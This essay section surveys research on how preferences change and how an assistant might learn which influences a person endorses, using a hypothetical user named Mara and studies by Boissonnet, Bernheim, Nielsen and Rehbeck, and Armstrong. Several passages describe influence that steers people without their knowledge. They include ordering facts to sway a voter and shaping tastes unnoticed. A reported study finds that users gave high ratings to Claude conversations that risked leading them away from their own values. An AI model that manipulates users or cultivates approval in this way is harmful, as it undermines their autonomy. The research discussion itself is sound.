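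Their main example is an employer who compares candidates by education, experience and gender. Only some of these attributes count for her at any time. If she strictly prefers one of two candidates who differ only in gender, gender counts. Her preferences change only when an attribute starts or stops counting. From time to time she becomes aware of certain attributes, which here means she can question them, and she decides whether each should count. Her second-order preference is a ranking of the sets of attributes she could judge candidates by.

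Two axioms make this testable:

- Restricted Reversals: take any two candidates and ignore the attributes that don't count. If what remains is the same in two periods, she must rank the candidates the same way in both. She may stop caring about experience, but she can't go from favoring more of it to favoring less.
- Acyclicity: once she has changed what counts, she can later settle on something different only if an attribute that the first change left alone has changed as well.

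Suppose the employer first judges by gender alone and then by experience alone. She was evidently able to question both, so she could also have used both or neither, and she must rank experience alone above gender alone, both together, and neither. Under acyclicity, she can't return to any of those three while education still doesn't count. She may then notice that men in this market tend to have more experience, which makes her new rule unfair to women too. If she switches to education alone, her history still satisfies the axiom.

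Boissonnet and colleagues prove that both axioms hold exactly when the person behaves as if she always moved to the best set of attributes that her awareness allowed. Her underlying ranking of candidates by the attributes that count and her second-order preference are then "essentially unique", so two analysts who fit the model to the same history can disagree only about comparisons that the history never tested. With three attributes, she could judge by any of eight sets. The employer's two changes show that she ranks education alone above five of the others, but not how she would rank education and gender together, or all three.

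A person's choices do not uniquely determine what she was aware of at each point or, in general, which attributes counted. If she is indifferent between a man and a woman with the same record, she may be ignoring gender, or she may consider it and value both equally. The difference might matter to an assistant trying to learn what she approves of.

A short history hardly tests acyclicity, which compares a change with what happens afterward, so a person who has changed only once can't violate it. Mara's year of videos contains one known change, from liking them somewhat to liking them more. Liking the same thing more may not even fit the model, which requires a change in which attributes count.

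### Two voters who learn the same facts in a different order

Boissonnet and colleagues count nudges and conformity as standard examples of change that is not deliberate, and a violation of Acyclicity may be a sign of either. But their own application to politics suggests that the test could miss some manipulation.

The application uses a special case in which people choose which attributes should count to make their favorite option look as good as possible. Two voters start out with identical preferences, ignoring every attribute of two candidates, D and R. Both voters like strong convictions and honesty. In illustrative numbers, D's convictions are worth 9 and R's are worth 16. If honesty counts, D gains 5 for being honest and R loses 5 for being corrupt.

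The first voter watches a debate and lets convictions count, which puts R ahead by 16 to 9. She then learns that R is corrupt. If she let honesty count, D would lead by 14 to 11, but her favorite candidate would be worth 14 to her instead of 16. So she ignores the corruption and stays with R.

The second voter hears about the corruption first. She lets honesty count, because that makes D worth 5, which is better than caring about nothing. When she later watches the debate, she lets convictions count as well, and D leads by 14 to 11. By then she no longer questions whether honesty should count. Both voters have seen the same debate and learned the same fact, but they support opposite candidates.

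Boissonnet and colleagues offer this as an explanation of political polarization. Their model also suggests, though the paper does not show this, that someone who controlled what each voter became aware of, and when, could steer her to either candidate without telling her anything false. A service that favored R would show the debate first, and one that favored D would show the scandal first. Both voters' histories pass the test, so an analyst would conclude that each had changed her preferences deliberately.

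In the model, each voter decided what should count whenever she had the chance, but she had no say in the order in which those chances came. The model reveals how she ranks ways of judging candidates, but not any preference about how her own preferences change, such as an objection to someone else arranging what she thinks about and when.

Letting both voters reconsider everything at once would remove the effect of the order, but it might not improve their judgment. With these numbers, both would count convictions, ignore honesty and support the corrupt candidate.

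### What Norma's choices can't reveal

All these methods assume that what a person chooses for herself is also what she would want someone else to choose for her. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, show why this can fail. In an example they take from earlier work, Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would feel terrible about leaving the friend with nothing, so she always splits it equally. Secretly, she wishes that someone else would make the decision and give her all the money.

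Suppose the whole sum is worth 10 to Norma and half is worth 5, but guilt would subtract 8 if she chose the whole sum. Taking everything is then worth 2, so she splits the money. A second woman feels no guilt but also splits the money, because she likes equality and values the whole sum at only 2. If a third party handed over the whole sum, Norma would be delighted, but the other woman would be disappointed.

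Choices among menus don't distinguish Norma from the other woman. Norma could give up her right to divide the money and let someone else take it all for her, but she would know that she could have shared it. If she feels just as guilty about that, she will keep the decision and split the money, as the other woman would. Bernheim and colleagues prove that the problem remains with any number of stages, including choices among menus of menus. Any value assigned to the outcomes themselves can fit every choice when combined with some set of feelings about choosing. An analyst can avoid the problem by assuming that only the last choice causes feelings, but can't use choices to test that assumption.

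They call this the non-comparability problem, and it applies to an assistant that might restrict what someone sees. If the assistant blocks videos on weeknights for Mara, she gets the same evenings as if she had blocked them herself, but without exercising control over her own life. Her decision to set a limit herself therefore can't show whether she would welcome one from the assistant. When Bernheim and colleagues surveyed people about measures to improve their own behavior, such as reminders to deal with important decisions, respondents expected to feel better and benefit more if taking part was voluntary.

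The researchers' solution combines choices with reports of feelings. In an online experiment, participants divided small sums with a partner, and sometimes a computer did it for them. In one choice, they could take $2.00 and give the partner $0.50, or take $4.00 and give the partner nothing. Participants rated their guilt, pride, satisfaction with the money and four other reactions to each option on a five-point scale. The researchers estimated the weight of each reaction from the participants' choices, then used these weights to compare situations that the participants could not choose between.

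Participants were better off with the same division when the computer picked it than when they picked it themselves, especially if the division was unequal. Their own choices therefore overstated how much they would want someone else to impose a more equal division. Ratings of happiness and satisfaction were not enough by themselves, because other feelings also helped predict what people chose.

The method assumes that people ultimately care only about their own states of mind. Bernheim and colleagues note that this leaves out anything a person never becomes aware of. The simplification is reasonable when studying how people divide a few dollars, but it is a serious gap when studying influence. If the service learned when Mara was tired and used this to influence her without her ever finding out, she would have no feelings about it to report. The method would then classify the influence as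 harmless, even if she would have been furious to learn of it.

### Ranking the choice itself

Economists usually treat feelings about choosing as something that gets in the way of measuring what people want. In *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025), they are the subject. Since choosing an option displays a preference for it, Ji ranks preferences by ranking such choices. The value of choosing x from menu A is

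V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)),

where v expresses the person's ideals and r(A) is a reference option, against which she judges the choice. The key axiom, Relativity, says that for any two menus there is an option on each such that the two choices are equally good. A poor person's gift of $100 may deserve more praise than a rich person's, but the rich person can match it by giving more. Without this axiom, one menu might be better than another whatever the person picked, which would mean that she cared about the outcomes on it and not just about the choice.

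In one version of the model, the reference depends on what people expect of themselves. For example, a person may think he should be generous but expect to be selfish. He can split money 5–5 or keep 6 and give away 4. Choosing the equal split is worth 1 on Ji's measure, because he resists his own selfishness. If a third option gives both people 7, choosing it is worth 0, because anyone would choose it. If his pride matters more to him than 2 extra units of money, he will prefer the menu without the 7–7 option, even though that option is best for everyone. Gul and Pesendorfer's model can't explain this preference, because the option he removes is neither a temptation nor against his ideals.

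Ji proposes to test the model by offering people such menus and seeing whether they remove the best option. But Ji recognizes that Norma's problem also arises here. Someone who discards the 7–7 option to feel proud of a 5–5 split may instead feel responsible for making both people poorer. Another proposal is to assign the menus to people and compare their welfare using the method of Bernheim and colleagues, but this relies on that method's assumptions about feelings.

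In one test, a person chooses someone else to divide money between the two of them, after seeing what several candidates did in earlier games with menus they hadn't picked. If she cares only about her own money, her ranking of the candidates is a ranking of their preferences. She also bears less responsibility for the division because she doesn't make it. Her choice reveals which preferences she wants another person to have for the sake of her own gain, but not which preferences she wants to have herself.

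The design could be adapted to questions about influence, although Ji doesn't do this. Mara could look at how two services had changed the tastes of earlier users, and by what means, and then pick one. She would be choosing between ways of being changed, a choice none of the other experiments offered. Her choice might still reflect the quality of the films, so the two services would have to be alike in everything else.

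### What each method assumes about the chooser

Each method replaces the missing knowledge of a person's planner with an assumption about how she makes one kind of choice.

| Evidence | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|
| Rankings of menus (Gul and Pesendorfer) | She foresees her temptations, ranks menus accordingly, and suffers only from the strongest temptation on each |
| Limits on phone use (Allcott and colleagues) | What she chooses in advance is what she really wants, and she doesn't set limits to please the researchers |
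| Prices people put on incentives (Carrera and colleagues) | Her errors may be large, but they cancel out across many people |
| A series of changed preferences (Boissonnet and colleagues) | She always moves to the best way of judging that she is able to consider |
| Choices combined with reported feelings (Bernheim and colleagues) | She picks the state of mind she prefers, reports it consistently, and cares about nothing else |
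| Choices among people with known records (Ji) | She reads the records correctly and wants only what the chosen person's preferences will bring her |

Researchers can partly check some of these assumptions. The service could copy the test from the gym by offering Mara two locks, one that keeps the shaping of her tastes off for a year and one that keeps it on. If she paid for both, neither choice would be strong evidence. If she paid only to keep it off, noise and politeness would become less likely explanations, and her choice would be better evidence that she objects than anything in her record so far. But she would have to know what the shaping involves, and she would probably be relying on the service's own description.

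## What people say they endorse, and how far it holds steady

The service could also ask Mara whether she accepts what it does to her tastes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to her answer too, so the service would have to assume something about how her answer relates to her view. The usual assumption is that people mostly mean what they say, which is most plausible when they understand the question and stand to lose something by answering carelessly. Economists have come close to those conditions by asking people which rules they want their own decisions to follow.

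### Rules that people want to follow and then break

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, offered 110 subjects, mostly students, six rules for choosing between lotteries. One rule was that a choice between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. For each rule, subjects could either let it determine a later choice or make that choice themselves. Either decision could affect their earnings, so they had a reason to accept only rules they agreed with.

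To test whether people would accept any rule they were offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Subjects accepted the real rules about 85 percent of the time and the opposites about 10 percent, so they seem to have had second-order preferences about the pattern of their own choices.

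The subjects then chose among lotteries that had led people in earlier experiments to break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had turned it down, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who saw only the choices could not have worked out who wanted to follow the rule.

Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed subjects where their choices had broken rules they had accepted. For each conflict, subjects could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. The table's first column of figures gives the share of subjects who accepted each rule. The other columns give the share of conflicts that ended in each of the ways listed, though a few ended in other ways.

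| Rule | Accepted it | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way every time | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore options you don't take | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you prefer A to B and B to C, take A over C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| If two lotteries share a part, ignore what that part is | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep your preference when both lotteries are mixed with the same third one | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
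| Take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Subjects changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of all 468 conflicts and dropped the rule in 13 percent. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed choices as mistakes by the subject's own standard. If they are right, the method does part of what Armstrong wanted from higher-order preferences, because the person, not the observer, decides which parts of her behavior are mistakes.

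An online version with 500 people weakens this interpretation. It tested only the mixing rule, which economists call independence, and its opposite. When people's choices conflicted with a rule, they changed their choices to fit independence 31 percent of the time, and to fit its opposite just as often. Some may have changed their answers to fit whatever rule was on the screen. For independence, people who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while those who scored above average did the two about equally often.

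Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the silly rules had made the real ones look good by comparison. They left the silly rules out, let every subject reconsider every decision, and showed subjects what each lottery would pay on the same draw. Seeing the payoffs this way can reveal a reason to break a rule. In one pair, both lotteries have a 20 percent chance of paying €30, but the first has a 62 percent chance of paying at least €9 and the second only 58 percent, so the first is the right choice under the last rule in the table. But on 20 of the 100 possible draws, the first pays nothing while the second pays €30, and someone who would hate to miss out on that much may prefer the second.

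Only 40 percent of these subjects accepted the rule about shared parts, compared with 82 percent in the earlier experiment. Herweg and colleagues count a violation as intentional if the subject broke the rule, broke it again when she could revise her choices, and ended up rejecting it. About 70 percent of the violations they could classify clearly were intentional.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the original data and repeated the experiment on the rule about ignoring options with 451 people. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the rules, but found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the one about ignoring options. They suggest the other rules may be too complex for people to recognize a violation even when someone points it out.

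So people can state such second-order preferences, but how firmly they stand by them depends on the rule and how the experimenter presents it. The rules also concern the form of a person's preferences, not what influences them. The service could adapt the method by offering Mara a rule such as "the service will never pick a video because I seem tired." A month later, it could show her the tired evenings when she had searched for such videos herself, and ask whether she still wanted the rule.

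### Arguments that persuade in both directions

People have been changing their minds about independence since the 1950s, when the economist Maurice Allais tried a pair of choices on Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational decision includes a version of the rule. The usual form of the puzzle has 100 lottery tickets. In the first choice, option A pays $1 million on every ticket, while option B pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $1 million on the rest. The second choice is the same, except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take A in the first choice, because it is certain, and B in the second. This violates independence, because tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A and B within each choice and so shouldn't affect the decision, and each option's payouts on the other 11 tickets are the same in both choices.

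Savage broke his own rule when he answered Allais's puzzle, then convinced himself that he had made an error. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, by Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, examines his reasoning in light of behavioral economists' claim that they can identify the latent preferences of people who break such rules. His correction would make sense if he had wanted to follow the rule all along, as that claim implies, but it would make just as much sense if thinking about the puzzle had given him a new preference.

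Allais held that breaking the rule was reasonable. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether ordinary subjects would agree with him after hearing the case against his view. According to Mongin (2019), subjects made a choice, read an argument against it, and chose again. In the final round, 17 of the 29 subjects chose as Allais would. MacCrimmon had earlier interviewed his subjects and seen them move toward the rule. Slovic and Tversky dropped the interview because an interviewer may persuade subjects while meaning only to clarify.

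Slovic and Tversky then asked a new group to rate the arguments before making any choices. These subjects tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but then mostly followed Savage's rule when choosing. According to Mongin, Slovic and Tversky drew no overall conclusion because they could not reconcile the two experiments.

Herweg and colleagues note that newer experiments with real payments have confirmed the first result. In one of these, 87 of 147 subjects initially followed the rule and 60 broke it. After reading the opposing argument, 33 of the 87 switched to breaking the rule and 32 of the 60 switched to following it, which left 86 people following it.

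To learn what Mara would endorse after hearing the arguments, an assistant would first have to choose which arguments to give her and in what order. For some people, that choice would determine what they endorse.

### Why the same person gives different answers

Suppose Mara says in March that she accepts the service's influence and in April that she doesn't. The service may have worded the question differently, or her view may have changed. She may be wrong about why she answered as she did in March. Or she may hold two conflicting considered views and have expressed a different one each time.

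The best-known evidence on wording comes from Tversky and Kahneman, who in 1981 asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. In one version, the first program would save 200 people, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the first. In the other version, 400 would die under the first program, and the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The programs were the same, but only 22 percent chose the first. Each person saw only one version, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of them would have answered differently with the other wording.

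The preference people express can also depend on whether they are asked to choose or to bid. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Slovic and Lichtenstein had people choose between a bet that was likely to win and one with a bigger prize, and later bid for each bet separately. People who had chosen the likelier bet often bid more for the one with the bigger prize. Mara might similarly choose a service that leaves her tastes alone over one that develops them, but offer to pay more for the second.

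*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studied changes over time by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The study analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each within about two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognize them. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and more often when the comparison was hard.

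Not all of this is random. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's decisions in each session, and models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which an AI trained on their answers should respect, or they may have been tired, which it should ignore. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to learn people's reasons.

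Asking people for their reasons helps only if they know them. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. In three of each person's 15 trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. People noticed at the time in only 13 percent of these trials. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the rejected face had, which can't have been why they chose the other one.

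In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg used a similar trick on a survey of moral opinions, which may matter more to people than a quick choice between strangers' faces. They showed people the reverse of two positions they had just taken. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. Some may have been too polite to object, but that would not explain why their arguments were often coherent and firm. If Mara says that she left the setting on because she trusts the service, she may believe it even if the real reason is that she never noticed the setting.

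A conflict between considered views is harder to document, because researchers have to rule out that the person overlooked it. Nielsen and Rehbeck came fairly close. They showed subjects each rule next to the choices that broke it and explained the conflict, and in 37 percent of cases the subject kept both. Fatigue may account for part of this. Subjects left the conflict in place 31 percent of the time at their first opportunity and 40 percent at their last, though that difference could be chance. When refusing a rule cost $1, people accepted more rules and so had more conflicts to resolve, and the share rose from 33 percent at the first opportunity to 65 percent at the last. Some subjects probably did not follow the explanation, since the rules that involve mixing lotteries produced the most unresolved conflicts. But others may have agreed with both the rule in general and their choice in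 the particular case, as the guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake would. Mara could want a service that broadens her tastes and also want nobody to shape them without asking her, and she might keep both wishes even after someone pointed out the conflict.

### When a change alters the standard by which a person judges it

Even someone whose answers had none of these faults might refuse a change beforehand and approve of it afterward, because the change can affect the standards she judges it by. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish changes that come from learning about the world from changes in what a person fundamentally wants. If Mara watches more short videos because she has found that they teach cooking well, she can approve of the change by her January standards, since she wanted to cook all along. If she has stopped caring about books, that is a loss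 by her January standards but may not be by her December ones.

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that some experiences both change what a person wants and teach her something she could not have learned any other way. Paul's main example is having a child, but the book also imagines an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they tell you that they love it and that you can't understand it until you try. You can't imagine what that life would be like, so you can't compare it with the one you have. Your friends know what it is like, but they now judge it as vampires. Paul thinks a person can still choose rationally in such cases by deciding whether she wants to discover what the new life would be like, but not by predicting how much she would enjoy it.

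In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should decide using a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Suppose Mara's January self values an evening of reading at 5 and an evening of videos at 2. If she keeps reading, her December self will agree. If the service shapes her tastes, her December self will value videos at 6. If her December self has weight *w* and her January self has weight 1 − *w*, reading scores 5 and videos score 2(1 − *w*) + 6*w*, or 2 + 4*w*. Videos score higher only if *w* is more than three-quarters.

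This makes the disagreement between the two selves precise, but someone still has to choose the weights, and the assistant can't infer them from what Mara does in the evenings. Fixed weights also can't distinguish Bob, whom the feed turned into a conspiracy theorist, from Diana, whose trainer got her off the couch. Their numbers are the same, so under any given weights, both changes count as good or neither does. To treat the two cases differently, the weight on a later self would have to depend on how that self came about. Mara's preference-change preferences are views about this, so the assistant would need them before it could calculate the average.

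### Approval before a change and approval after it

The main argument for the earlier view is still that the influence did not produce it. Choice-blindness research has shown that later approval can be easy to create. In a 2014 study by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people who had mistakenly accepted a rejected face as their own choice became more likely to pick it when they chose between the same faces again. Believing that they had chosen it seems to have made them like it more. A service that told Mara in December that she had chosen to develop her taste for videos might therefore increase the approval it was trying to measure.

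Paul's point supports the later view, since only the later self may know what the change is like. The earlier view was also shaped by outside influences. Mara's January tastes owe something to her school, her parents and whatever she used to watch, and she may never have approved of those influences either. Relying on the earlier view therefore favors old influences over new ones.

Neither argument defeats the other, but an assistant can still learn something from whether a user says she is happy with an influence afterward. Suppose its standard is what she would have said in advance if she had known everything relevant. Suppose also that 95 percent of users who would have accepted the influence later say they are happy with it, and that 80 percent of those who would have refused say so too, because the influence worked on them. If the odds were even to begin with, learning that a user is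 happy lowers the probability that she would have refused only from 50 to 46 percent, while learning that she is unhappy raises it to 80 percent. Regret is the better evidence here because the influence pushed her toward being happy with it.

The same reasoning applies in reverse if the later view is the standard. Most people are wary of unfamiliar things, so Diana's refusal in advance is weak evidence of how she will eventually judge her trainer, while her acceptance would have been stronger evidence. An assistant can be fairly confident when a person gives the same answer before and after the influence. When the answers differ, the calculation can correct for caution and for the effect of the influence, but it can't justify the choice of which view to use as the standard.

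### What users of AI assistants approve of in the moment

Developers often train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a rating given during a conversation is about as immediate as approval can be. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) compared such ratings with the risk that a conversation would lead people away from their own values. They used an AI model to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that the user might come to hold false beliefs, hand over moral judgments, or let Claude make personal decisions for them.

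Each kind of severe risk appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk. In some of them, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and sent Claude's messages almost unchanged.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to the average conversation. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and came back to write things like "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had actually acted against their own values, such as expressions of regret, appeared in 0.018 percent of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270.

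We can't tell from these figures how often approval turned into regret. The ratings and the 270 cases come from different sets of conversations, and privacy limits kept Sharma and colleagues from following anyone beyond a single conversation. They think their count is probably a minimum, because people who regret taking an assistant's advice have little reason to return and say so.

Regret also doesn't reliably show that the action conflicted with the user's values. Someone whose message ended a relationship may disown it because of how things turned out, but might have remembered it as exactly what they wanted to say if the reply had been warm. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to hand over such decisions, and they do not treat deference as harmful in itself. A shy man who has used scripts for a year and would choose them again may give the same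 thumbs-up as someone who cringes at them the next morning.

Researchers could get the missing comparison by asking a sample of raters again after a month. Half of them could reread the conversation without being reminded of what happened next, which would help separate regret about the advice from regret about the outcome. Until then, the evidence supports only the conclusion that some users can give high ratings to conversations whose influence they later reject, so an assistant can't treat a thumbs-up as endorsement of how the conversation affected the user.

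### A noisy answer or no answer

If Mara has a settled view and her answers are merely noisy, more data will help. Suppose she accepts the service's influence but gives the wrong answer 20 percent of the time, because she is distracted or presses the wrong button. If her errors are independent, the majority of nine answers is right about 98 percent of the time.

Repeating a question doesn't remove errors that have the same cause each time. If Mara misunderstands what the setting does, she will misunderstand it all nine times. The service then needs different data, such as her answers to several wordings or her answers before and after a demonstration. Comparing answers over time can also separate inattention from a change of view. If inattention causes the disagreement, two answers a month apart should disagree as often as two answers in the same hour. More frequent disagreement over the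 month suggests that her view has changed.

More data may also show that there is no underlying view to find. With ten times as many subjects, Tversky and Kahneman would have had more precise figures than 72 percent and 22 percent, but they still would not have known which wording brought out people's real view. Many of them may have had no view about the programs apart from the wording. Similarly, if Mara accepts the influence whenever the service calls it "discovering new interests" and objects whenever it calls it "changing what you like", a thousand answers would reliably establish that pattern. But we could not tell from them whether she endorses the influence itself unless we assumed that one description was the fair one.

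A person with no settled view is easy to confuse with someone who is indifferent, since both may answer yes half the time. Philosophers sometimes tell them apart by adding a small bonus to one option. If Mara is indifferent between having the setting on and off, offering her a free month's subscription to turn it off should be enough to make her choose off. If she is still as torn as before, she probably doesn't rank the two options as equal, and may not rank them at all. The test isn't conclusive, because she may find the offer suspicious or not care about a free month.

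Incomplete preferences are probably common. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that someone browsing a film service has a preference between every pair of films on it, and they count settling on an order as a change of preference. Many people have probably thought less about how their tastes develop than about which film to watch. If Mara is one of them, a question from the service may lead her to form a view. She may then hold that view sincerely for years and give the same answer every time, even though a differently worded question could have led her to hold the opposite view just as firmly.

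## Building one set of preferences from conflicting ones

If Mara wants a service that broadens her tastes and also wants nobody to shape them without asking her, the service still has to decide what to show her tomorrow. Armstrong's 2019 research agenda addresses such conflicts through synthesis, a procedure that combines a person's many preferences into one utility function, which scores every outcome on a single scale. He also explains the agenda in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). Armstrong had earlier suggested using second-order preferences to decide which behavior counts as biased. The agenda uses them to adjust how much each of a person's other preferences counts.

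Armstrong wants the combined set of preferences to be adequate rather than elegant. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he objects to some philosophers' view that a person should refine her preferences until they all fit together. He argues that very simple preferences fit together most easily, so this process could discard much of what she cares about.

### Preferences inside mental models

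The procedure starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons within a person's mental model that vary one thing and hold the rest fixed. When Mara thinks she would rather be rich than poor, she pictures her life with more money and everything else unchanged. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong represents such a judgment as a function that compares two sets of imagined situations. Its sign shows which set she prefers, and its size, or weight, shows how strongly. He admits the weight is hard to define.

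An AI would also have to work out what the mental model is about. Armstrong suggests testing this by prediction. If some pattern of activity in Mara's brain stands for being rich, then that activity should help predict how much money she has. The test has to limit how complex these patterns can be, because otherwise someone could define a pattern to match almost anything.

Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result doesn't cover evidence about people's mental models. Such evidence could distinguish people who behave identically, as the source code distinguished Alice's two poker programs. For example, two women might act the same way in every situation and both say they would rather read, though one has compared the two kinds of evening and the other has only learned that people approve of the remark.

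However, nothing in either brain shows that such comparisons are what the woman values. Armstrong calls treating them as her values a normative assumption, which the designers choose to make. Other designers might infer her values from what gives her pleasure, or from the habits that govern most of her day, and reach different conclusions. If Mara picks up her phone every evening without comparing anything, that habit expresses no preference under Armstrong's definition, though an economist who infers preferences from choices would count it as one of her strongest.

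Gut reactions are also hard to classify. Someone may be afraid of flying and wish they weren't, yet enjoy being a little afraid on a roller coaster they know is safe. The agenda suggests treating such reactions as subconscious partial preferences, but notes that they become confusing when the person only partly endorses them.

### Questions that Mara never hears

At any moment, a person has very few preferences in mind. To find the others, Armstrong uses one-step hypotheticals, which are short events that would prompt a person to imagine a situation and judge it. A friend's question or something on a television in the background could do this. The person doesn't have to answer. Each event must be the first of its kind within a short period, perhaps a week, so that no earlier one has influenced her.

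Nobody could ask Mara thousands of questions and have each one be the first she hears, so the AI would have to estimate how she would react. *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) describes someone whose attitude to a violin would change after one or two real questions, which would taint any later answers. A commenter wonders whether the earlier answers might be the tainted ones. Requiring each question to come first treats those earlier answers as untainted, so it favors a person's initial reaction over her view after more thought.

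Mara's estimated answer to a question may depend on its wording, even though the question can't change her because she never hears it. When a reader asked whether the hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to choose, Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both. He expects different wordings to produce contradictory answers, as they do in experiments, and considers the pattern of contradictions useful information.

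An earlier post, *Resolving human values completely and adequately*, took another approach to people who have no view yet. In Armstrong's example, someone who has never thought about liposuction might oppose it after reading that lazy people use it to cheat, but accept it after reading that efficient people use it to optimize. Armstrong proposes averaging the views this person would hold across many possible futures, counting only futures in which they form those views without undue influence from the AI. He says that defining these futures is vital and that he has not yet done it.

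This gap matters especially for Mara's preferences about influence, because the AI would need to know which influences are undue before it could learn which ones she accepts. One-step hypotheticals avoid this circularity by limiting the length of each question. The limit is a crude standard, but the AI can apply it without already knowing her views.

*Simple and composite partial preferences* describes ten firefighters who could save a relic from the fire at Notre-Dame, with a 10 percent chance that all of them die. Whether they should go in is a short question, but answering it may require combining several judgments, such as those about the relic and the firefighters' lives. The agenda tries to separate such composite preferences from simple ones. Mara's view of a setting that develops her tastes is probably composite too, because it may combine her views on variety, privacy and being left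 alone.

People can also be wrong about their own future tastes. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* gives the example of someone who wants apples today and expects to want them tomorrow, but will want oranges instead. An AI that asked only today would record the wrong preference for tomorrow. Armstrong calls this a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time, although doing so gives the AI more time to influence them.

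### From comparisons to a single scale

Partial preferences cover only the situations a person has imagined, so the AI groups similar preferences and extends them to other situations. For example, a fear of being mugged in an alley might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere. The AI gives less weight to preferences about very strange situations, where familiar concepts may no longer apply, and then combines all the preferences into one set.

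Armstrong first planned to turn each partial preference into a utility function and take their weighted sum. He reports in *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* that this fails. In one example, the sum gave two options equal utility even though the only direct comparison between them favored one.

His replacement appears in *Full toy model for preference learning*, where a robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot prefers a cube in the right bin to one in the wrong bin with a weight of 20. It prefers the right bin to the floor, and the floor to the wrong bin, with a weight of 12 each. These weights don't fit together, because two steps of 12 make 24 rather than 20. The procedure therefore looks for a compromise. Armstrong's figures match a rule that minimizes the sum, over all comparisons, of

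w × (U(better) − U(worse) − w)²,

where w is the weight of the comparison and U is the utility of an outcome. If the floor is worth 0, the right bin is worth 10.46 and the wrong bin −10.46. The robot cares less about eggs, with weights of 17, 9 and 9, so the right bin for an egg is worth 8.60.

Missing comparisons cause more trouble. The robot dislikes eggs moving along a conveyor belt and out of the room, but has no view on whether an egg is better on the belt or on the floor. The procedure sets the average value of each category to zero, so an egg at the start of the belt scores 2, more than an egg on the floor, even though the robot never preferred the belt. An egg that has left the room scores −2. Armstrong agrees that these values are odd and says the common-sense values would start at 0 and go down to −4.

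Adding may also be wrong for preferences about the kind of person someone wants to be. Suppose one way of life gives Mara 9 units of satisfaction from videos and 1 from reading, while another gives her 4 and 5. The first has the higher total, 10 against 9. But if being a reader is part of who she is, videos may not make up for hardly ever reading. For such cases, Armstrong suggests using something close to the minimum of the two numbers, which favors the second life because its minimum is 4 and the first's is 1.

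### How much a wish to be a reader should count

Once the AI has weighted the ordinary preferences, second-order preferences raise or lower those weights. Suppose Mara's preference for video has a weight of 6 and her preference for reading has a weight of 4, but she also wishes to be a reader. If this wish multiplies the weight of video by 0.7 and that of reading by 1.5, reading outweighs video by 6 to 4.2. If the multipliers are 0.9 and 1.1, video still outweighs reading by 5.4 to 4.4. Reading outweighs video whenever its multiplier is more than 1.5 times the multiplier for video.

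In Armstrong's toy model, second-order preferences raise or lower the weights of other preferences. The robot wishes, with a weight of 1, that its preferences about cubes and eggs mirrored each other. This lowers each weight for cubes by 1 and raises each weight for eggs by 1. Under the rule above, the right bins are then worth about 9.84 for a cube and 9.22 for an egg, which are closer together than before. The robot also wishes, with a weight of 2, that only preferences involving bins mattered. Its preferences about the belt have weights of 2 and 1, so this wish removes them.

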